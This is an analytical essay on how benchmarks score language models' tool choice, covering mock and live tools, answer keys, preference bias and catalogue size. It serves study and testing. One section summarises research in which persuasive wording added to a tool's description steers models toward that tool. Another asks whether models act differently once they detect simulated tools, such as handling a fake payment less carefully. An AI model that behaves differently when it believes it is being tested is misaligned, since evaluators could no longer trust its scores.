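The 18.5% figure is best read as the result for these tasks and models. The evidence that outcome scorers often err is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

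### Three scores instead of one

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose replacing the single verdict with separate scores for tool invocation, task completion and verified outcome. They don't precisely define how the last two differ. A natural reading is that completion means the model did everything the user asked, while verification means that the state of the environment confirms it. Suppose a model calls the right tool to cancel a booking, the tool returns an error, and the model tells the customer that the booking is canceled. The model would get credit for invocation but not for completion or verification. It would pass if graded only on its choice of tool, and if it were graded only on the outcome, it would fail but the grade wouldn't show where the problem began.

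Separate scores also help testers find mistakes in their own test. In the $708 case, the calls and the database were both right and only the text check failed, which suggests an error in the answer key. If the test had reported only an overall "fail", testers would be more likely to blame the model.

Tool-Veritas applies part of this idea. After each turn, a program checks facts about a simulated environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar has a new event. A judge model then grades only what the program can't check, such as whether the tested model communicated clearly, and can't overturn a failed check. If a tool returns an error, the tested model gets a limited chance to correct its call, and the test records success after a correction separately from success on the first attempt.

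The researchers ran six models on 70 tasks, which gave 420 verdicts, and experts agreed with 401 of them (95.5%). In all 19 disagreements, the test failed a trajectory that the experts passed. This is promising, especially for apps where an unearned pass is dangerous. But the tasks differed from those in the audit, so comparing 95.5% with LiveMCPBench's 69% is weak evidence about which grading method is better.

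The tasks were also fairly easy for most of the models. The experts passed 365 of the 420 trajectories, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. For two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, it would have agreed with them exactly as often as Tool-Veritas did. Tool-Veritas's main advantage is that it wrongly passed no trajectories, while a program that passed everything would have wrongly passed 55. The published results test the combination of fixed checks and a restricted judge, but they don't test the three-score proposal because they contain no separate score for tool invocation. Grading one set of saved trajectories with both Tool-Veritas's method and the older ones would allow a direct comparison.

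## Whether mock tool responses measure the same thing as live tools

Tool-Veritas and τ-bench both use simulated tools. Whether a model's score on either test would carry over to live tools depends on what the test grades and when the model first sees a mock response.

If a test scores only the first tool the model picks, mock responses can't change the score, because no tool has responded yet. The score can still change if the mock tools' schemas differ from those of the real tools, because the model reads the schemas before it chooses.

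Mocks start to matter when a response can influence a choice that the test scores. That depends on where they enter:

| Where the mock enters | Example | Choices it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice, as evidence about a candidate tool | a canned text that stands in for moving a robot | the first choice and later ones |
| After the choice, as a fixed return | the same error message for every call to a tool | later choices only |
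| Throughout the task, as a simulated service | a program that stores calendar events and returns them on request | later choices only |

A mock tool's response can affect which tool the model chooses next. For example, a model asked "What is 18% of the population of Lyon?" might start by calling a mock search engine. If the search returns 520,000, the model has a number to send to the calculator. If it returns an error, the model might search again or give up. If it returns a page that already works out the 18%, the model no longer needs the calculator. A test that expects a search and then a calculation could therefore give the same model different scores, depending on which response the testers wrote.

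### Canned responses in GEAR

GEAR tries every tool before choosing one, which is awkward for tools that do more than return text. Lu and colleagues' ten-tool test included Sleep, which pauses the whole program for a set time, and Movement Controller, which tells a robot to move. GEAR used canned texts during selection, such as "Sleep for 20 seconds" and "Robot is moving forward for 0.3 meters", so that nothing paused or moved. The real tool was meant to run only if GEAR selected it.

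The experiment doesn't show whether GEAR picks the mocked tools, Sleep and Movement Controller, when they are the right choice, because they appeared only as distractors. The targets were the four original tools plus a multilingual question-answering tool and a time-zone converter. A version of GEAR that could never select a mocked tool would have scored at least as well.

GEAR's chatbot trial is slightly more informative. More than half of the users used the chatbot's image generator, for which GEAR also had a mock response. GEAR presumably selected this tool correctly at least some of the time, but the survey results don't include a separate selection accuracy for it.

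Mock responses also pose a problem because the testers write them. GEAR compares the form of each tool's response with that of a draft answer, so Lu and colleagues defined a special pattern for each of the two mocked tools. They set each pattern's frequency by hand to 0.02, the same value they gave to numbers in this test. If a user wrote "Wait 20 seconds", the Sleep tool's score would depend partly on whether GPT-Neo's draft resembled the researchers' text for Sleep, so a different canned text could change which tool GEAR chose.

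A mock can also remove a useful check. In GEAR, a real tool gets no credit for form if it can't parse the trial call. A mock that returned its text after any call, even an invalid one, would always get some credit, making it a stronger distractor than the real tool.

### StableToolBench and the problem with live services

A fixed response may be enough to test a single call, but in a longer task the tools have to respond to whatever the model sends. ToolBench, a 2023 test, used live web services for this, and its scores soon became hard to reproduce. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated four of ToolBench's published runs with the original settings and got a lower pass rate each time. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the test's services, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the service was unavailable, and some because it refused access.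 A model could pick the right service and still fail because the service had shut down.

To measure the effect of such outages, StableToolBench had up to half of the working services return a fixed message reporting no useful results, and pass rates fell considerably. ToolBench's scores were also unstable because its judge model, GPT-3.5, was inconsistent about which tasks were solvable. Across six runs on the same 200 tasks, it rated between 116 and 168 as solvable. StableToolBench therefore uses a stronger judge and keeps only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of models rated as solvable.

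It also puts a program between the model and the services. When the model makes a call, the program works through these steps:

1. It looks for the same call, with the same arguments, in a cache of recorded responses, and returns the recording if there is one.
2. If there is no recording, it sends the call to the live service.
3. If the live service fails, GPT-4 Turbo acts as a simulator and writes a response, using the service's documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples.

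The program saves each new response, so the next model to make the same call gets the same response. This keeps scores much steadier. When the researchers switched off half of the working services, pass rates stayed within the normal variation between gradings because the simulator supplied the missing responses.

That is some evidence that simulated responses can replace live ones without changing pass rates much. But Guo and colleagues require only that simulated responses be reasonable, not true. In their example of a question about today's weather, any plausible temperature is acceptable. A model that reports an invented temperature can pass, so a steady pass rate doesn't mean users would have received correct answers.

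The cache also covers some models better than others. It supplied about 97% of the responses for the 2023 models whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, but between 76% and 91% for newer versions. An earlier cache with 92% as many recordings supplied only about 35% of the responses for every model. The last 8% of the recordings accounted for most of the matches, probably because they came from runs of the same models. A model released later would depend more on live services and the simulator, so two models on the same leaderboard could be tested with quite different mixtures of real and simulated responses.

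The simulator's settings also affect scores slightly. Changing the version of GPT-4 Turbo and the randomness of its output moved average pass rates by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on which model was being tested. The researchers consider this acceptable given the variation in grading, but it makes a gap of three or four points between two models hard to interpret unless both were tested with the same simulator settings.

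### MirrorAPI and a direct comparison with live tools

Much of the same team later trained a model to imitate web services. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 95,000 pairs of calls and responses from more than 7,400 services. They recorded responses from live services, then had GPT-4o write further pairs in the same style. For about 44,000 pairs, an OpenAI reasoning model also wrote an explanation of how the service might have produced its response.

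They tested the result, MirrorAPI, on recorded calls that it had not seen in training. The table shows how close the simulated responses were in meaning to the real ones, measured by cosine similarity on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Recorded calls | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, services seen in training | 52.8 to 55.8 | 88.7 to 94.2 |
| Successful, new services | 63.1 | 69.9 |
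| Failed, new services | 36.0 | 94.1 |

GPT-4o imitated failed calls worse than any other group of calls. A judge model that rated how well each response followed the documentation and the request also scored it lowest on failed calls, at 2.1 out of 10. Its BLEU scores, which count shared sequences of words, were low for every group and not noticeably lower for failed calls. The weakness matters because models use errors to decide what to do next. If a model leaves out a required argument and the simulator returns a plausible result instead of an error, the model gets no sign that it needs to correct its call.

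MirrorAPI's advantage depends heavily on having recordings of the service it imitates. On successful calls to new services, its responses were only about seven points closer to the real ones than GPT-4o's were. On 200 calls recorded for StableToolBench, its BLEU score was 27.1, compared with 84.9 for a version further trained on about 110,000 recordings from that test. A tester simulating a company's private tools would therefore probably need to record many of their responses first.

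The same paper also compares models' scores with live and simulated tools, which is more direct evidence than the similarity of the responses. The researchers couldn't use the StableToolBench tasks for this because many of the services had disappeared, which would have put the live condition at a disadvantage. Instead, they had GPT-4o write new requests for services that still existed, then removed the unsolvable ones and any on which a service failed during trial runs, leaving 158 requests.

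They then ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA, an older open model trained to use tools, on these requests with live services, with GPT-4o simulating the services, and with MirrorAPI simulating them. For all three models, scores with MirrorAPI stayed close to the live scores, while scores with the GPT-4o simulator were significantly lower. A poor simulator can therefore make models look worse at using tools than they are.

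The comparison is limited evidence about tool choice because both of its measures are based on the final answer, and two environments can produce the same pass rate even if the model calls different tools in each. The comparison also included only requests for which every live service worked, so the close match may not hold when a service fails.

### Simulators written as code

MirrorAPI imitates web services that return information, but many useful tools also change data. A calendar tool, for example, has to store the meeting the model has just created. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) simulates applications of this kind, including Slack, Instagram and the workplace platform Lark. Testers can't easily share the real applications because they require personal accounts.

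They opened test accounts and sent real calls to each application. People wrote valid calls, and a language model made them invalid by leaving out required fields, using the wrong type of value or combining arguments that contradict each other. A language model then read the recorded responses and wrote a Python program that reproduced each tool's behavior. The programs share a file of invented users, chats and calendars, so changes made by one call remain for the next.

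To check the programs, Wang and colleagues took 50 real interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half failed, and compared the live outcomes with the simulated ones. They also tested a simulator built only from the tools' documentation:

| | From documentation only | From recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
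| Agreement with Lark | 58% | 94% |

The documentation-only simulator rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because it enforced rules that Lark doesn't have. This could plausibly explain the low scores with the GPT-4o simulator in the MirrorAPI comparison, although that paper doesn't test it. False rejections would also distort scores for tool choice on longer tasks, since a model that gets a false error from the right tool may reasonably try another one.

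Agreement of 94% is good for a single interaction but less reassuring over a long task. If errors were independent and equally likely on every call, only about 54% of ten-call tasks would run without a simulator error. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the exact state of the account before each interaction, which was a fair way to test the logic of each tool but left out errors that build up when one wrong response changes the stored data. Lark is only one of the 12 applications they simulated, and the check compares responses, not the scores of models using them.

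*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also reports 94% agreement, but against an easier standard. A language model simulated 20 tools from ACEBench, a test whose tools are ordinary programs with known behavior, and matched the programs on 151 of 161 calls. Programs written for a test have little of the undocumented behavior of a live service.

Most of the mismatches came from the order of the checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's login before or after it checks the arguments. Even this difference could affect which tool a model calls next, because a model that gets a login error may call a login tool, while one that gets an argument error will probably correct its call to the same tool.

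### Replaying recorded responses

A tester can avoid most invented responses by replaying real ones. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are a different team from GEAR's, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore 993 live tools and recorded every call. They then wrote tasks whose answers were already in the recordings. One task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The recorded responses to two domain lookups give the years as 1994 and 1997.

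During the test, a program returns the recording if the model makes exactly the same call. If the call is only similar, a language model decides whether an existing recording fits, whether to write a new response based on similar recordings, or whether to return an error. Over 124,765 calls by a small model at various stages of training, the outcomes were:

| What the model received | Share of calls |
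|---|---|
| Recorded response to an identical call | 33.1% |
| Recorded response to a call judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| Newly written response | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that, excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses were byte-for-byte copies of real ones. Across all calls, 51.5% received a real recording, and some of those recordings came from a slightly different call, such as a search for the plural of the same word.

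The errors are the main concern for scoring tool choice. Suppose two weather services could both answer a request, but the recordings cover only one. A model that picks the other gets an error and may then switch to the recorded one. Its calls then match the reference more closely than they would have with live tools, where its first pick would have worked. If it doesn't switch, it fails a task it could have completed with live tools.

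The researchers argue that mock tools rarely return errors for valid calls, because most errors follow calls that are wrong. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way from the recordings, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. But a valid call that nobody had recorded also counts as a major difference, and the resulting error could be why the run fails. Distinguishing these calls from wrong ones would require sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live tools and seeing how many work.

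Replay also has an advantage over live tools, because weather and stock prices change and can make a live test's answer key outdated. Firefly keeps its answer key valid by giving priority to the recordings from which each task was made.

Some evidence suggests that practice with replayed responses helps with real tools. After training in Firefly's simulator, the small model improved on MCPMark, a separate test that runs real tools, from 40% to 60% on file tasks and from 9.5% to 13.3% on the standard set of database tasks. These gains don't establish that a score in the simulator predicts a score with live tools, since a model can improve on both and still do much better on one.

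### Mocked customer-support tools

Recordings are less useful when the right response depends on the customer. In the customer-support test by Laskar and colleagues, a language model wrote the responses for 281 tools from a company's production system. For each call, the model received the tool's schema, the arguments, the earlier conversation and a description of the invented customer's situation, so the same billing tool could show an account as paid in one scenario and overdue in another.

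The testers could also make tools fail on purpose to check whether a model recovers. The schemas match those of the production tools, so a score for the model's first choice of tool would not depend on the quality of the mocks. But the published pass rates cover whole conversations, and a wrong mock response early on could affect everything that follows. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that their mocks are still simulations and that a language model can miss subtle errors in a procedure.

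They also kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had completed successfully with the mocked tools. This removes scenarios that the mocks make impossible, but it may also remove difficult ones that a real support agent would face.

### Outages, delays and undocumented behavior

Live tools have problems that mocks often leave out. MirrorAPI doesn't simulate connection failures, and its developers removed recordings of temporary outages from its training data. They kept about 10,000 failed calls, all caused by faulty arguments. A model tested with MirrorAPI has to correct its own mistakes but never has to replace a tool that has stopped working.

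Mock responses can change which method looks best. StableToolBench compares a single chain of steps with a search method that lets the model go back and try another call. In the 2024 results, the search method raised GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate from 53.1% to 60.6%. When a version of MirrorAPI supplied all the responses, GPT-4o scored 30.9% with the search method and 32.0% without it. The comparison is loose because the two sets of results use different models and judges. However, Guo and colleagues suggest that trying again became less useful because fewer tools failed. A developer who relied on the newer result might drop a method that helps with unreliable live services.

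Mock and live tools can also differ in speed. A cache can respond almost immediately, so a model doesn't have to decide whether to wait for a slow tool or switch to a faster one. Recorded responses can also be out of date. This doesn't affect scoring when the answer key comes from the same recording, but the test doesn't check whether the model notices that a price or a forecast is old.

Real services also behave in ways that their documentation doesn't mention. MirrorAPI's developers filtered out responses that contradicted the documentation, because many services are poorly documented and the mismatches could have harmed training. As a result, the simulated tools match their documentation more closely than real ones do. In MCP-Persona, the simulator built from documentation returned generic error messages instead of Lark's specific error codes. Without the specific code, a model might not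 realize that it first needs to look up a user's ID with another tool.

Mocks can therefore lower a model's score by returning false errors or raise it by leaving out outages. Testers can add failures to a mock, as Laskar and colleagues did, or add delays, but they need to know how often each problem occurs in the live system. Otherwise the score depends on a failure rate they made up.

### Can a model tell that a response is fake?

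A model might also behave differently if it detected that its tools were not real. It could handle a simulated payment less carefully, or stop calling a tool whose responses seemed unreliable. This would again not affect the first choice of tool, at least if nothing in the request or the schemas revealed the test.

StableToolBench reports a human evaluation of how realistic its simulator is. Three annotators saw pairs of real and simulated responses from 70 services and were asked to pick the one that looked more like a real response. They often couldn't decide, but when they did, they chose the simulated response more often. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, an evaluator found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

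These results are weak evidence about whether a language model would detect fake responses. The annotators judged individual responses, while a model on a long task processes many responses together and could find contradictions between them, such as a customer whose address changes from one call to the next. The low scores with the GPT-4o simulator don't show that models detected the fake responses either, since inaccurate responses could lower the scores even if undetected. None of these measurements shows whether a model that detects a fake response then chooses different tools.

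A paired test could show whether mock responses change which tool a model calls. Testers would run the model with live tools and save the conversation up to a tool response. They would continue it many times from that point, using the live response in half the runs and a mock in the other half, and compare which tool the model calls next. If the mock contained the same facts as the live response and differed only in style, a consistent difference in the next call would suggest that the model was reacting to the style. Testers could also count how often the model wrote that a response looked simulated, and check whether its choices changed most in those runs.

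## Whether a request has one correct tool

Tool-grounding accuracy counts any choice other than the target tool as an error. This is fair only if no other tool in the catalogue would have served the user equally well, and GEAR's results include a case where one would have. With ten tools available, GEAR picked the target, a question-answering tool, for 33.4% of commonsense questions. One of the six added tools, Multilingual QA, was the same tool with a translation step in front. Given an English question, it could translate from English to English and then answer as usual. When Lu and colleagues also counted Multilingual QA as correct, the same choices scored 49.1%.

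GEAR scored 64.7% on these questions with four tools, so accepting the second label recovers about half of the drop. GEAR still sent 51% of the questions to one of the other eight tools. Random choice among ten tools would score 10% with one correct tool and 20% with two, so the two scores also have different baselines. The original label is defensible, because Multilingual QA makes an extra translation call to get the same answer.

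The four original tools also overlapped. Lu and colleagues illustrate a call to the question-answering tool with a question about the century in which the Normans first gained their separate identity. This is a factual question, and the target tool for factual questions was Wikipedia search. Lu and colleagues report that these two tools competed with each other on the questions meant for either one, while the calculator and the translator had no strong competitor on sums and translations.

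### One label for a whole dataset

GEAR assigned one tool label to each dataset, with no exceptions for individual questions. Lu and colleagues' worked example for the calculator is about a store with 86 pineapples. The owner sells 48 and throws away 9 rotten ones, and the question is how many are left (29). If the question were instead how many pineapples the store had at the start, the answer, 86, would already be in the text and no calculator would be needed. But in a dataset labeled "calculator", a model that answered without using one would be marked wrong.

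Even real sums may not need the tool. GPT-3 answered 78.7% of the ASDiv arithmetic problems correctly with no tools at all.

Someone who labels requests one at a time can catch the pineapple exception, but may still overlook a second suitable tool. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) describes this problem in tests of the search step that narrows down a large catalogue. For each request *q*, the correct answer is a set of tool combinations:

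C(q) = every combination of tools in the catalogue that can fully solve *q*

The usual label names just one of the tools that could handle a request. If a catalogue has two equally good translators, A and B, and the label is A, a search program that finds B gets no credit. Training on that label also teaches the program that B is a wrong answer. A program can then improve its score by learning which of two equivalent tools the labelers picked, and the paper argues that no one can currently tell how much of a reported gain comes from this.

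### Two copies of the same tool

When two tools do exactly the same job, neither choice is wrong, so scoring against a label that names one of them measures only the model's preference. Several teams have studied what those preferences depend on.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 BFCL requests that each need a single function and offered the model two copies of it. The copies took the same arguments and had the same name apart from a final 1 or 2, but one had an edited description. The researchers ran each request in both orders and counted how often the model called each copy with the right arguments:

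| Edit to one copy's description | GPT-4.1: edited | GPT-4.1: original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited | Qwen2.5-7B: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it the most effective function, to use whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| Says it is actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
| Uses a professional tone | 50.6% | 45.7% | 37.4% | 38.0% |
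| Combines several edits | 75.6% | 6.2% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

Adding one sentence to the description of one copy of a tool made both models use that copy more than seven times as often as the other, and the combined edits raised this to more than eleven times. But the edits barely changed how often GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly, which was 81.0% of the time with identical descriptions, 78.9% with the added sentence, and 80.6% with the combined edits.

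A user would hardly notice which copy the model chose, but the choice would affect its score on a test with a single label. GPT-4.1 would score about 78% if the target were the copy with the added sentence and about 10% if it were the plain copy. Both figures count only calls with correct arguments, so they slightly understate how often it chose each copy. A model can therefore score high simply because the target tools have more persuasive descriptions than the distractors.

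Following such a description is reasonable when the model has nothing else to go on, but any developer can write one. More reasoning didn't help. In a wider comparison of ten models, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the copy with the added sentence in 87.2% of cases and the plain copy in none.

The order in which tools are listed also affects which one a model uses. When two copies of a tool had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. A test that always listed the target first would give higher scores to models that favor the first tool.

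### Preferences among real services

Exact copies of a tool are rare outside experiments, so Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) used real web services in *BiasBusters*. They assembled ten groups, each with five services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests per group that all five could handle. They ran each request five times on each of seven models, putting a different service at the top of the list each time.

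They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split. If *K* is the number of services and *Pᵢ* the share of requests that go to service *i*, then

bias = ½ × the sum over all services of |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

Suppose one of five services gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each. An even split would give each service 20%, so the first is 40 points above and the other four are each 10 points below. The bias is half the sum of these differences, ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which means that 40% of the requests would have to go to a different service to make the split even. A model that always used the same service would have a bias of 0.8, the maximum for five services.

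The seven models' average bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the same measure for positions in the list, where DeepSeek was the most biased, at 0.50. When a model had no clear favorite among the services, it tended to rely on the order in which they were listed.

If testers had labeled one service in each group as the target, a model's accuracy would have been the share of its choices that went to that service. Five of the models, from five different companies, tended to favor the same services, so all five could do well on such a test. A tester might take their agreement as evidence that the label was right, but it would show only that the models had similar preferences.

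The reasons for these preferences are only partly clear. Services whose descriptions resembled the request tended to get more use, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training data also affects the choice. After Qwen3-8B was trained further on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text about one language-identification service, that service's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This was still below an even share of 20%, but it means a model can gain accuracy on a test just because its training data mentioned the target tools more often.

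### Which part of a schema matters most

Services differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference drives a model's choice. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) compares candidate tools that differ in only one part of what the model sees: the server's name, the tool's name, its description or its arguments. It tests five recent models on five tasks, including sending an email and placing an order, with 50 requests per task.

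To separate the effect of an edit from the effect of list position, they fitted this formula to the models' choices:

probability of choosing tool *i* = exp(β*xᵢ* + γ*ᵢ*) / the sum of the same expression over all tools

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the tool has one version of the edited part and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of the edit, and γ*ᵢ* is the effect of the tool's position. The edit multiplies the odds of choosing an edited tool over an unedited one by exp(β).

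Changing the arguments had the largest and most consistent effects. Among the clear effects with three tools, the median size of β was 3.82 for arguments and 1.48 for server names, which correspond to changes in the odds by factors of about 46 and 4.4. Tool names rarely mattered. When two order-placing tools differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models picked the first one listed at least 92% of the time.

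An email experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why arguments matter so much. They renamed the argument `to` in one of two otherwise identical tools. The models chose the renamed tool 1% to 10% of the time when the new name was `recipient_id`, and 35% to 51% of the time when it was `receiver`. The researchers think `recipient_id` looks like a request for an internal ID number, which the user hadn't given, instead of an email address. Consistent with this, the preference for the other tool largely disappeared when both tools had a short description of each argument.

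So some of these preferences are sensible guesses about which tool will work. They still make a high accuracy score harder to interpret, because the target tools may have had clearer argument names than the distractors. Public catalogues are much less tidy. In a collection of 367,174 tool records, Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of arguments.

A single label works well when only one tool can fulfil the request. In a variation on the email task, the researchers gave one of two email tools an extra `cc` argument and asked the models to copy in a second person, which only that tool could do. All five models chose it every time, even when it came second in the list. When the researchers also renamed its `to` argument `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time. Their other choices were errors, and tool-grounding accuracy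 would have correctly counted them as such.

### Accepting any suitable tool

Defenders of labels can reply that overlap is a fault in particular answer keys, and that testers can fix it by accepting every suitable tool. *ETOM* (2025) does this with "equal function sets", groups of tools that can replace one another. It used a small model to find tools with similar descriptions and a language model to check each pair. It then retrieved the ten most relevant tools for each request and had a language model select all that could fulfill it. People verified the results. This produced 95 sets.

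The main drawback is the work, some of which testers have to repeat whenever they add a tool. They may also need a separate set of interchangeable tools for each request. For example, Li and colleagues' two email tools are interchangeable for an ordinary message but not for one that needs a copy sent to someone else.

Accepting more tools as correct also makes a test easier to pass by luck. Blankenstein and colleagues built a set of 1,000 requests with eight tools each, two to five of them suitable. Based on the counts of suitable and unsuitable tools, a random choice would be suitable 42.5% of the time. They used the requests to test a remedy for bias. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the suitable tools, and a program picks one of them at random. The model found 89% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable.

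Picking at random from such lists would score close to 100% if any suitable tool counted as correct. If testers had labeled one suitable tool per request at random, the same choices would score about 33%, and no system could expect to do much better without knowing which tool they had labeled. On the groups of equivalent services, the remedy also cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias, the average of its service and position biases, from 0.38 to 0.09.

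### Asking experts to relabel the requests

Another reply is that careful people should write the labels. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), a different team from MetaTool's, did this for part of ToolBench in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* The original reference for each task was a GPT-3.5 solution, which included tools irrelevant to the task. Three trained experts picked out the correct tools. At least two labeled each task, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed.

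The 400 tasks in the study required at least 800 expert judgments, plus training and regular meetings. This produced a much cleaner answer key but didn't fully solve the problem of equivalent tools. The experts saw GPT-3.5's solution while they worked, which may have drawn them toward the tools it used. And a model passed only if it used every tool on the experts' list, so one that used an equally good substitute would fail.

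GPT-3.5 is a risky source of labels. Blankenstein and colleagues found that its preferences among equivalent services differed from those of most newer models. If its choices are used as the answer key, newer models could lose points for picking a different tool that works just as well.

### Leaving out ambiguous requests

Huang and colleagues also removed ambiguous tasks. This fix takes the least work and makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be wrong. But it also makes the test easier than real use, where users send ambiguous requests.

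Suppose that 70 of an app's 100 typical requests have one clearly correct tool and experts disagree about the other 30. A model picks the right tool for 67 of the 70, and users are happy with its choice for 18 of the 30. A test that leaves out the ambiguous requests would score the model at 96%, while users would be satisfied with its choice for 85 of all 100 requests. Testers who remove requests should at least report how many they removed, so readers know how much of the app's traffic the score covers.

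The reason a request is ambiguous also matters. If two translation tools would both do the job, removing the request loses little information about the model's ability. If the experts disagree because the user's intent is unclear, the request tests whether the model can notice that and ask the user, which is a useful skill.

### Ranking tools by cost and reliability

A last reply is that tools are rarely equal in price, speed and accuracy, so one is usually the best choice. Lu and colleagues used this reasoning for time-zone conversions. They labeled the dedicated converter as the target because the question-answering tool could also attempt the conversion, but less accurately. By the same logic, the plain question-answering tool is a better choice than Multilingual QA for an English question, and 33.4% is the right score after all.

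A model may have no way of knowing which tool is best. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) gives the example of two tools that both answer questions. When asked how long flu is contagious, one draws on sources such as Reddit and the other on a medical journal. If neither description mentions the sources, a model can only guess which to use, and a wrong guess isn't evidence of poor judgment.

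Their benchmark therefore lets models learn from experience. In one part, a model plays chess by choosing among tools that suggest moves. The tools look identical but differ in playing strength, so the model has to infer from the results which is strongest. A single correct label makes sense here because one tool is better and the model has a chance to identify it.

To use a ranked answer key with an ordinary catalogue, somebody would have to measure each tool's cost and reliability, give the model that information and keep it up to date. Otherwise, the key would partly test knowledge that the model was never given. Faghih and colleagues suggest something similar, with a trusted third party or a shared network collecting records of how tools have performed in use. Testers could avoid choosing a target tool by grading the outcome instead, but Vaghasiya and colleagues found that these grades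 are often wrong too.

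## Whether scores hold with more tools and different wording

Even with a fair answer key, a score measures only how a model does with one catalogue of tools and one prompt. Developers add tools, and users phrase requests in ways testers didn't anticipate. A score is more useful if it predicts how a model will do after such changes.

GEAR's scores changed a lot when Lu and colleagues went from four tools to ten. Part of any such fall is just arithmetic, because random choice scores 25% with four tools and only 10% with ten. A simple formula removes this part. Suppose a system knows the right tool for a share *k* of requests and picks at random among *n* tools for the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives

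corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

A perfect system gets 1 and a random one gets 0.

| Type of request | Accuracy, 4 tools | Accuracy, 10 tools | Corrected, 4 tools | Corrected, 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 85.0% | 74.0% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Translation | 83.1% | 80.5% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Open questions | 61.0% | 40.7% | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Commonsense questions | 64.7% | 33.4% | 0.53 | 0.26 |

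After the correction, the translation score doesn't fall, but the other three scores still fall clearly. The commonsense score halves, partly because of the overlapping tool Multilingual QA. On two of the three commonsense datasets, the score dropped as soon as Lu and colleagues added that tool.

The two sets of scores come from different settings as well as different catalogues. For the ten-tool test, Lu and colleagues added three patterns to GEAR's formula and lowered the assumed frequency of numbers from 0.05 to 0.02, which gives numbers more weight. These changes could explain some of the change in accuracy.

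The larger catalogue also changed which method was better on arithmetic. With four tools, description matching beat GEAR by 14 points, but with ten, a version of GEAR that used only the descriptions scored about 72%, slightly below the full method's 74%. Description matching may have lost its advantage because the added tools included an exponential and a logarithmic calculator, whose descriptions probably resemble the ordinary calculator's.

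The correction for guessing matters mainly for small catalogues. With 370 tools, it lowers an accuracy of 70% to 69.9%, so guessing can't explain a large drop in accuracy between two large catalogues.

### The same requests with up to 3,000 tools

*RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger catalogues with a benchmark called RFCD. RFCD draws its requests from BFCL and two other collections, Glaive and Tool-Call-Data. Each request that needs a tool comes with its target tool and distractors picked at random from the same collection. The request and the target stay the same while the catalogue grows from 5 tools to 500, or to 3,000 for Glaive.

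A program checks each call in three stages and stops at the first failure:

1. The tool that the model named has to exist in the catalogue.
2. The call has to meet that tool's schema, with every required argument present and no invented or misspelled ones.
3. The request has to support the argument values. A text value has to appear in the request, and a number has to match one of the numbers in the request, if it contains any.

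None of these stages checks whether the model picked the right tool. In one item, the user asks for a new random password, and the correct tool is `generate_random_password`, which takes a length. The ten-tool catalogue also includes a distractor called `generate_password`, which takes no arguments. A call to the distractor would pass all three stages. The answer key also sets the length to 12, which the user never specified, so a model could call the correct tool with a length of 16 and still not match the key. Garimella and colleagues therefore compare calls with the answer key separately, using F1.

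They ran six small open models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each, and no frontier models (the most capable ones available). These are the average pass rates when each model had one attempt:

| Tools in the catalogue | BFCL items | Glaive items | Tool-Call-Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.8% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 60.4% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| 50 | 27.2% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 23.8% | 19.3% |
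| 500 | 7.2% | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| 3,000 | | 26.8% | |

On BFCL items, the pass rate averaged 62.6% for catalogues of up to 50 tools and 9.1% for those with 100 to 500. Garimella and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of competing tools in the prompt.

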